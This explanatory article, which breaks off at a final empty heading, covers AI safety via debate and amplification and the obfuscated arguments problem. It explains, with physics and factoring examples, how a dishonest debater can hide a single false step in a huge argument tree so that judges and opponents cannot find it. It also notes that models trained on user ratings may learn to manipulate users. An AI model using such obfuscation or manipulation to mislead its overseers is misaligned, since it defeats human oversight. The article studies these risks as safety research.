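# Obfuscated arguments and the performance ceiling on AI debate and amplification

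## Debate, amplification and the question of a performance ceiling

Debate and amplification are two methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check directly. Researchers at OpenAI described both in 2018 papers. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who wins. In amplification, a model learns to match the answers a person gives when helped by many copies of the model. Both methods rely on decomposition, which means repeatedly splitting a claim into smaller claims that together imply it, until a person can check each one.

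The inventors hoped that systems trained this way would be about as capable as systems trained without that requirement. The main threat to that hope is that a dishonest debater can easily produce a false argument that an equally able opponent cannot easily refute. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

### Answers that people cannot grade

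Any training method needs a signal that measures how well the model did. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But nobody can take in enough of a proposed economic policy, or of the defences of a large computer network, to grade it. Developers can sometimes wait for results, but in the paper's example of a public transit system, that takes about ten years. Developers who lack the right signal tend to use a stand-in, such as user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit, and a model trained hard on user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

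Li and colleagues give a more current case, an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent must make dozens of choices, each with several defensible options, and follow unwritten rules. One is that it shouldn't calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the finished work by reading it.

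Mathematics has the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that when OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. Someone has to read the arguments that have no Lean proof, and DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that there isn't enough human attention to keep up.

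### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explained their zero-sum debate game with a question about where to go on vacation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see the question. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge initially leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent sees nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge then picks the winner, under an instruction such as favouring the agent who said the most useful true thing.

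Alice may not change her answer during the debate. If she responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The agents follow one line of disagreement to its end rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and the weather in February. If Alice opens with a poor destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so her best policy is to open with the best destination she knows.

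Debate is meant to be a training method. The two agents are normally copies of one model, which plays against itself many times, as Go programs do. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer. They can also save human time by training another model to imitate the judge. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a single transcript proves little by itself. It counts as evidence only if the losing side raised the best objections available, which training is supposed to make it do.

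Debate depends on the claim, made by Irving and colleagues, that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regarded this as an empirical claim and tested it once, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The researchers then let two players who could see the whole image take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit announced beforehand. The true digit won 88.9% of the time. That is a large gain, but it is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning, because the players' advantage lay in seeing more than the judge and no game lasted longer than six moves.

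### Amplification and its rounds

Amplification is slightly older than debate, which Irving and colleagues came upon while trying to understand it. In amplification, a person faces a question too big for her. She asks a copy of the model a useful subquestion, reads the reply, asks another, and after several of these writes her final answer. Christiano and colleagues treat the person and the copies as one system, and train the model to predict that system's answer from the question alone.

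At the start the model's replies are random, so the person can only answer questions she could have answered alone. The model learns to copy those easy answers. She can then split a somewhat harder question into easy ones and combine the model's replies, and the model learns the harder answers too. At each stage the person with her helpers does slightly better than the model alone, so the model has better answers to learn from.

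In Barnes's version of the holiday question, one copy looks up flight prices, another the climate and another the travel restrictions. A model that imitates the whole team does the work of two levels of people asking and answering questions, and repeating the process adds more levels. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the ideal end point as a massive tree of humans consulting one another.

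Each round of amplification needs to produce only a small improvement. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model can still learn from ten copies of itself working together even if they do only 10% better than one. Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and the researchers acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split up real problems.

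### One path through a large tree

An argument tree breaks a claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until a person can judge each end point, or leaf, directly. These trees grow very fast. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a research organisation that studied decomposition, describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of its own. If every copy can also delegate to 100 copies, there are 10,000 at the second level and ten billion at the fifth.

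Nobody could read that whole tree, but a judge who follows one path down it reads only five exchanges. Barnes described the hope to Filan roughly as follows. One debater has the whole tree in its head, and the other moves down through it, looking for a leaf with a flaw. If an opponent with every incentive to find a flaw picks the path, and the leaf at the bottom turns out to be sound, the judge has reason to trust the parts that nobody read. Debate that follows one path and leaves the rest unread is called recursive debate. Amplification uses a similar tree but doesn't follow a path down it. The person handles only one question and the answers to its immediate subquestions, and the depth builds up over the rounds.

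Both methods therefore assume that a suitable tree exists, meaning that a correct answer has a human-judgeable argument, one in which a person can check every step, however many there are. Ought uses the term factored cognition for breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. The model needn't have reached its answer through such an argument. Christiano and colleagues expected trained models to use their own shortcuts and treat a problem as a whole.

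Such an argument may not always exist. Hubinger notes that amplification would fall short if hard tasks need flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce. Barnes says debate works poorly for knowledge of the form "this rule of thumb worked on all the data I have seen", since checking it would mean going back through the data. Even when a step can be checked in principle, an actual judge may be unable to check it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never met either term might still see whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but Irving and colleagues leave open whether people can do this reliably.

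### What a weak judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they need, to study what questions a limited judge could decide. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or the cube. Exponential growth is much faster, and the work can double with each added symbol. Five classes of yes-or-no questions matter for debate, and each contains the ones listed above it.

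| Class | What it contains | Matching kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions a program can answer in polynomial time | The judge answers alone |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | A system supplies the answer with its evidence, and the judge checks it |
| MA | As NP, except that the checker may make random choices and, rarely, a mistake | The judge checks a written proof with the help of random choices |
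| PSPACE | Questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | Debate between ideal debaters |
| NEXP | Questions where a "yes" may need an exponentially long proof, which takes exponential time to check | Debate between ideal debaters with cross-examination |

The 2018 result is that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which perfect play in a debate gives the right answer. The argument replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program *H* that reads a question *q* and returns true or false. Alone, *H* can settle questions in P. If Alice may submit one piece of evidence *x*, the answer is yes when some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true, which covers questions in NP. If Bob may then respond with *y*, Alice wins only if she has an *x* that makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every possible *y*. Further turns alternate between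 "there is a move" and "for every reply" in the same way. By a textbook theorem, any PSPACE question can take this form, with a suitable *H* and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question.

Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2<sup>100</sup>, a 31-digit number. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. The judge checks only that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 100 splits, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob cannot win.

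Alice has to know the exact count for every range that comes up, and Bob has to know which half contains the error. The theorem assumes they know this, since Irving and colleagues allowed the debaters unlimited computing power and restricted only the judge. Without that power, Bob might be certain that Alice's total is wrong but not know which half to challenge. According to Li and colleagues, Barnes pointed out in 2020 that existing protocols fail for equally matched debaters with limited computing power. For such debaters, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE to roughly MA.

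Cross-examination lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what came afterwards, so it is hard for the opponent to keep changing its story. With cross-examination, a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in NEXP, though this result still assumes that there is no limit on how strong the debaters are. Hubinger presents it as a strong theoretical argument for debate, but notes that no real model is arbitrarily strong and that the practical gain over NP might be very small.

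Irving and colleagues took the theorem as a sign that supervision need not be the bottleneck, so that the only limits would be the strength of the models and the ability to train them. They did not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that raw computing power is the right way to picture an AI's advantage. They think AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. A system that seems to do so, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If so, much of what a strong model knows is closer to Barnes's rule of thumb than to a long calculation, and debate handles that kind of knowledge worst.

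### Two kinds of competitiveness, and the ceiling

Hubinger separates two ways in which a safer training method might fail to compete. It lacks training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals would lose that lead by using it. It lacks performance competitiveness if the finished system couldn't do the jobs people want advanced AI for. The natural baseline for performance is an unconstrained system of similar size and compute, trained for results alone, with no requirement that its answers survive debate or decomposition.

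The need for human judges mostly affects training, where it limits how much data a team can collect. A model that imitates the judges can ease this limit. Irving and colleagues also worried that debate might reduce performance, because playing the game might take up capacity that a network could otherwise use for knowing the answer. They replied that direct training often needs helper networks too, that arguing against oneself is a good way to think, and that a loss in performance may be acceptable because people may not want answers that nobody can explain.

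A bigger network could make up for lost capacity, but a performance ceiling is harder to get around because it limits which correct answers the method can reward. Suppose a model has learned from the records of hundreds of cities and can reliably predict that one of two transit designs will cause chronic delays. It may be unable to break this prediction into steps that a person can check, or there may be too many steps for either debater to search for a mistake. In either case, the judge has no good reason to prefer the model's answer to a well-constructed case for the other design, so the right answer gets no more reward than the wrong one. An unconstrained system trained on how transit systems actually turned out would be rewarded for the right answer. The debate-trained model may well have learned the same information, since debate doesn't restrict the network itself, but its training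 doesn't reward reporting it.

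## The human physics debates that revealed the problem

The theorem behind debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it can't show that honesty wins when people or real AI systems argue. In 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing this with people in every role. Two people who understood a physics question argued about it before a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means the rules allowed. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

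### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first six months of the work. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of the concepts but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team looked for questions that attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, with one clear answer but no short, decisive argument for it.

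The researchers left out formal mathematics, where they were already fairly confident that debate would work. They also dropped a question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, because videos clearly show what a slinky does but nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation of why. This choice of questions favoured debate, since the debaters always had reasons for the correct answer and not just observations.

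The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They chose such a high target because they wanted debate to give honesty a clear and systematic advantage, not just to make judges slightly more accurate than those who had seen no debate. Early free-text debates fell well short of this target, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

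Many of the judges the team hired through crowdwork websites rushed or reasoned poorly, so the team introduced a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one question wrong on an easy physics quiz. The physics condition kept out people who could have solved the debate questions alone. Another participant, who never saw the debate, decided what the question's wording meant so that the debaters wouldn't spend their time arguing over definitions.

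In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. By then, judges had five minutes and read only the final round. Debate was easier than amplification to test with people. Barnes told Filan that an amplification tree with 30 nodes needs 30 people, each unaware of the wider context, while a debate over the same tree needs two debaters and a judge.

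### Tricks that new rules could stop

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters often got away with not answering questions. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had addressed.

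The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Under the 2019 rules, each debater supports an answer with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objects to the other side's claims. One disputed objection becomes the topic of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater can no longer change the subject once the debate has narrowed to a weak claim.

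However, short claims are often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The remaining ice does displace more water once the air has gone, but the ice and air together don't. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the opponent questioned whether displacement increases, and the ice and air together if the opponent questioned whether the water would spill over. The opponent had too few characters to explain the switch to a judge who saw only one part of the argument.

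The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a saved copy of the opponent. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If it says "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from there to the spilling water. If it says the air is included, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and doesn't sink. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

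Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team approximated this rule. When an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters could replay the debate from the point where the unclear term first came up. In another version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate gave the answer.

*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, lists several more tricks and the rules that dealt with them. For example, a dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but together suggested the wrong answer, which left the honest debater no false claim to attack. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims really supported, and the debaters could choose it as the next topic.

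A dishonest debater could also keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could settle. The remedy was to deduct a small part of a debater's score each time they chose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where a mistake lies recovers those points by reaching it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument never recovers them.

Claims about probability needed a different scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever debater's estimate was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best average score when they state the probability they believe. Under this rule, the exaggerating debater gains a little in 98% of cases and loses heavily in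 the other 2%.

Debaters also needed a way to say how claims depend on each other. An honest debater may know that A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a 50% chance would suggest that both might well be true. Under the revised rules, the debater can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true, so the judge can see that the argument fails. But the next round can examine only one of the two claims, and the honest debater still doesn't know which to choose.

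### The trick that survived

Barnes had run into this difficulty in 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle, by which a fluid at constant height has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

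A judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but Barnes and colleagues wanted one small claim to decide the debate. They doubted that weighing two large arguments against each other would work in fields the judge doesn't understand.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for making such arguments. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must have enough substance that it helps to support the wrong answer if everyone assumes it when it is false. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

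The even odds matter because they force the opponent to guess which part of the argument to attack. An opponent who knew that the subclaim was false would attack it, and one who knew it was true would attack the step from the subclaim to the answer. Whichever part the opponent picks, the dishonest debater repeats the procedure on that part. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected many false assumptions, from which it is easy to argue for a false conclusion.

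The same problem can arise in the game of counting primes by halving the range. Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who can count exactly only in short ranges and must estimate the rest. Suppose the dishonest debater overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess evenly, with about four in each half and two in each quarter. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so the choice is a guess, and each guess leaves behind about half of the remaining errors. After three guesses, about one error is left in the range under discussion. If many more splits follow, the debate will probably end on a short range where the dishonest debater's count is correct.

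### One false leaf in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which shows exactly where the flaw is. Here, A → F means "if A is true, then F is true". This is false only when A is true and F is false.

Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A with a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims, A and A → F. If both were true, F would follow. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims must be false, either A itself or, if A is true, A → F. The honest debater can work this out and still not know which claim to challenge.

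If the honest debater challenges A, the dishonest debater picks another statement, B, with even odds of being true, and defends A with two new claims, B → A and (B → A) → A. If the honest debater challenges A → F instead, the dishonest debater uses a third such statement, C, in the same way. The argument has four leaves, and the truth of A, B and C determines which leaf is false.

| What is the case | The only false leaf |
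|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B → A |
| A is false, B is false | (B → A) → A |
| A is true, C is true | C → (A → F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

In the second row, B → A is true because B is false. The other leaf, (B → A) → A, is false because B → A is true and A is false. If A is true, both leaves that support it are true regardless of B, and the flaw is on the other side of the tree. When A, B and C are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

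The dishonest debater defends A with B → A, and not simply with B, because B → A can't be false when A is true, so true claims never get false support. If the dishonest debater used B alone, half of the true claims would rest on a false one. Each new level would then add more flaws, and the honest debater would soon find one.

The dishonest debater can keep splitting claims like this for as long as the debate lasts. Each level doubles the number of leaves, but only one is ever false, so after ten levels there is one false leaf among 1,024. An honest debater who guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Otherwise, the judge will examine a leaf and find it true. A judge who checked 100 leaves at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding the flaw.

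This takes the dishonest debater very little work. A ten-level tree has 1,023 splits, but a recursive debate follows one path, so the debater needs only the ten statements along the path the opponent chooses. Cross-examination doesn't help the opponent. It catches debaters who change their story, but the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently because they don't know where the flaw is either.

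The example assumes a good supply of statements that are as likely to be true as false, and whose truth neither debater can work out but the judge can settle once the debate reaches them. In a physics debate, the statements must also bear on the question. We can't tell by logic alone whether debaters can usually find such statements.

### What the judge sees

A judge can't simply distrust any argument with so many steps, because honest arguments are often just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew part of the tree for some correct answers. One tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. Another, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one particular node in the iceberg tree, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces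 on the iceberg.

The debaters also disagreed very little about any single step. In the 30-node tree, their widest disagreement at a leaf was over a claim that the honest debater gave roughly a 100% chance of being right and the dishonest debater gave 96%. But if an argument depends on 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being right.

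A judge has to be extremely sure of each step to side with the honest debater. Suppose the honest debater gives a step a 99.9% chance of being correct and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule like the one the team used, the honest debater scores better only if the judge puts the chance at about 99% or more. Barnes and Christiano say that judges often needed that much confidence, and that expecting it was probably unreasonable.

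| | Argument for a correct answer | Obfuscated argument for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 30 nodes with less than half written out | 1,024 leaves in the ten-level logic example |
| Defender's confidence in a step | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Opponent's confidence in a step | Slightly lower (96% at the widest gap) | Slightly lower (99.9% in the logic example) |
| Opponent's objection | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it | There is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it |
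| Result of checking one step | Correct | Almost always correct |

Barnes and Christiano looked for other features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The steps of an obfuscated argument don't match the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but the same can be true of an honest argument. An expert may reach the answer through a shortcut or trained intuition, then have to spell out a long chain of steps for a judge who lacks that intuition. Obfuscated arguments also tend to fail if any one step is wrong, but so do many honest ones.

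The honest debater can also try to persuade the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Barnes and Christiano thought this might work in their example about the prime factors of a very large number, where one side's proof is clearly easier to check than the other's. In other cases, the opponent may not have been able to find the flaw. Or the honest debater may know only from long experience that the opponent would have found it, and can't prove this to the judge.

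A judge who can't tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one has to treat them alike. Trusting both lets dishonest debaters win, but distrusting both means that a correct answer loses whenever the only argument for it that a human can judge is long and fragile. Amplification has a similar problem when a person splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

### How much the debates established

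Barnes and Christiano published worked debates and argument trees, but they don't say how many debates they ran, how often the dishonest side won, or how often judges were right. They show three obfuscated trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and say they could build one for every physics question they had been studying. They also give examples from free-text debates, where they found it less clear that obfuscation helped the dishonest side, because a debater there has so many other ways to cause confusion.

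Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the trick works. They had invented some arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could get good at making more. She said this need not convince others, though she was pessimistic herself. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate may take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose and make it look like honest play.

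Later experiments with human judges have measured accuracy but haven't tested this trick. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But each debater had only three turns of at most 100 words, which left no room for a large argument tree.

A reader of the 2020 report noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the steps, as you would expect from anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. Barnes replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically but that she would be excited to see someone do it. She warned that a test might not settle the matter, because AI systems may be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally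 good at it.

The same reader wondered whether physics is a special case. Barnes didn't answer directly, but she pointed out that an argument only has to look sound to the judge. An expert may find it suspicious and still be unable to explain why. She later told Filan that in mechanics she could sometimes sense that something was wrong, because arguments about energy are usually simpler than the alternatives. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. If she is right, lay judges will do worse as the subject gets further from everyday experience. Barnes and Christiano also note that mathematicians have accepted some incorrect proofs for years, which is some evidence that physics isn't special.

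The honest debaters may also have been able to argue better. A case built on several independent lines of evidence can survive a mistake in one of them, and the report doesn't show how often the debaters could have made such a case.

The reader suggested holding a second debate about whether the dishonest side's argument is of this suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could win it. The honest debater's real reason for suspicion might be that they have solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy, which is hard to prove to anyone without that experience. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already warned that a debate about whether someone is arguing fairly may be harder to judge than the original question.

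Kovařík and Carey had also described a problem similar to obfuscated arguments. In their mathematical model, the world is a long list of facts, the debaters take turns revealing one true fact each, and the judge has patience for a fixed number of turns. A dishonest debater can reveal a fact that seems to ruin the honest debater's case, even though one or more other facts repair it. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal each of those facts. With enough of these distractions, the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression that may be wrong.

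Claims that depend on many facts at once are also hard to defend in this model. The honest debater has to reveal every fact, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. If each side has as many turns as there are relevant facts, the right answer always wins. With one turn fewer, the judge can end up completely wrong.

Longer debates would solve both problems, because the debaters in the model know every fact and the honest one can always give the right reply. But in an obfuscated argument the honest debater doesn't know what to reply to, and extra rounds help only if there are enough to search a large part of the tree.

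## The factoring example and the size of the ceiling

In the physics debates, the honest side was sometimes sure that an argument contained a flaw but could not find it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the same problem with an example where the length of the search can be calculated. They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. It comes from a set of public challenges for testing RSA, an encryption system that is secure only while nobody can factor such numbers. The question for debate is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

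### A test that finds no factors

The honest debater can answer yes after a quick calculation. By a theorem of Pierre de Fermat, 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime *p*. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite (non-prime) numbers pass Fermat's test, so programs use a stronger version, the Miller–Rabin test. Any number that fails this test is composite, and a computer can run it in less than a second on a number the size of RSA-2048. In the debate, the honest debater defends the test with a lemma and the claim that the lemma implies the test is correct.

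The dishonest debater has to argue that RSA-2048 is prime. They pick a number *X* and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, choosing *X* so that the two claims look about equally likely. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which.

If they could, they could also factor the number. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which for RSA-2048 is about 1.6 × 10<sup>308</sup>. Someone who always knew which half of the remaining range held that factor would find it after about 1,000 halvings.

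*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trick with more pieces. The dishonest debater cuts the range into several intervals and denies that any of them contains a factor. When the opponent challenges one interval, the dishonest debater cuts that one up in the same way. Suppose there are ten intervals each time and the debate covers only factors up to the square root. After 300 rounds, the disputed interval holds about 160 million numbers, few enough for a computer to try them all. But an opponent who guessed every time has only a one in 10<sup>300</sup> chance of having reached an interval that contains a factor.

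The dishonest debater has to make only 300 cuts and, as in the physics debates, needn't know where the flaw is.

### The same objection on both sides

The honest debater can only reply that one of the denials is false, though they can't say which. The dishonest debater can respond the same way to the proof that the test works, claiming that either the lemma or the step from the lemma to the test must be wrong, but that they don't know which. As in the physics debates, checking a single statement won't help the judge, because nearly every statement in the dishonest argument is true too.

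A reader of the report asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. For the Miller–Rabin test, the judge could, because the proof takes only a few pages of a textbook. Barnes and Christiano argue more generally that anyone with enough computing power to check every step doesn't need a complicated debate. Both debaters can write out their whole proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can check them for mistakes. The difficulty arises when the honest argument is also too long to read in full, so the judge can only sample it.

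### How many checks it takes to find a flaw

Suppose an argument has *N* leaves, exactly one of which is false, and the judge checks *k* different leaves at random. The chance of finding the false one is *k*/*N*. With a million leaves and 1,000 checks, that is one in 1,000. For a 95% chance, the judge would need to check 950,000 leaves.

Factoring is far worse, because even if each leaf covered a billion possible factors, it would take more than 10<sup>299</sup> leaves to cover all those below the square root, and only one leaf would be false.

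Sampling works much better when a false conclusion needs many false leaves. If a fraction *f* of the leaves is false, *k* independent random checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one false leaf is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A claim that a region has warmed might rest on a million thermometer readings, at least 1% of which would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least 10,000 readings must be bad. A judge who checks 300 readings at random then has at least a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%, chance of finding a bad one. A billion readings would take no more checks, because the chance depends on the fraction of bad readings, not the total number.

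| Leaves in the argument | False leaves needed to support a false conclusion | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 950,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | About 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | About 300 |

These figures assume that the judge never errs. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one in every 1,000 true leaves. In 100 checks of a perfectly sound argument, the judge will report a flaw about 9.5% of the time. If one leaf in a million is false, that rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, so honest and dishonest debaters receive almost the same reward. Heavier penalties for reported flaws don't help, since honest debaters would incur them nearly as often as dishonest ones. If 1% of the leaves were false, the judge would report a flaw about 67% of the time, and training could easily pick up the difference.

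Random checking is the worst case, because a debater may have some idea of where the flaw is. In a tree with ten levels and two branches at each split, a debater who picks the right branch 99% of the time at each split reaches the flaw in 90% of debates. This falls to 35% if the debater is right 90% of the time, and to less than 1% if the debater is right 60% of the time. A debater's knowledge of the subject must therefore be very reliable at every split to replace a search.

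Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if a random search would turn up its flaws. The argument must either be small enough to search or robust enough that it fails only when it has many flaws. Such arguments may still be much too large for an unaided person to understand, but they may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, and this limit is the ceiling. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no argument that fits under it, though they don't try to estimate how many.

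Barnes returned to the point in a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She wrote that small size and robustness trade off against each other, and that the key measure is how fast the judge gains evidence about who is dishonest while exploring the tree. An argument that needs every step to be correct, as most mathematical proofs do, does badly on this measure unless it is short.

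### From PSPACE and NEXP down to MA

Complexity theory describes the same limit in terms of how much the debaters can write. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE and NEXP results assume, but they hoped that models could represent a huge argument in clever ways and unpack only the parts the judge needed to see.

By the end of 2020, they considered this too optimistic and wrote that "if the debaters are in P then we can only trust conclusions in MA." A debater in P has only polynomial time, so it can write only an argument of polynomial length, and MA covers roughly what a judge can settle by checking a written proof of that length. If the judge can't trust the parts of a tree that nobody has read, it can rely only on a written argument that someone can check in full.

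A reader suggested a rule that leads to the same result. Each debater would first write out a detailed argument in language the judge understands, then quote passages from the other's text and demand support for them. The reply was that this works only when the whole argument is short enough to write down. The full tree for counting the primes below 2<sup>100</sup>, for example, has about 10<sup>30</sup> leaves.

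P and MA describe how the required computation grows as questions get longer, which reveals little about whether a particular training run has enough compute. Two procedures can both take a polynomial number of steps and still differ greatly in length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, considers a model that solves a problem in *t* steps, each of which takes another *t* steps to explain to a person. If *t* is 10,000, the full explanation has 100 million steps. A recursive debate needs only about 20,000, because the debaters write out the model's own steps and then explain only the step in dispute. But if neither debater knows which of the model's 10,000 steps is wrong, the opponent has to go through the explanations of all of them, which again takes 100 million steps.

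Barnes and Christiano say that being limited to MA caused serious trouble in the debates between people, though they admit it may sound like an academic complaint. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can defend in a reasonable time with an argument that a layperson can check step by step.

This becomes a problem for a trained model when its concepts lead it quickly to an answer but don't help it find flaws in an opponent's argument. The model can then fail because every argument that people can follow is too long and unwieldy for it to find an error in, or because it has an argument in which it would detect any error but can't convince the judge of this.

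### How common such gaps are

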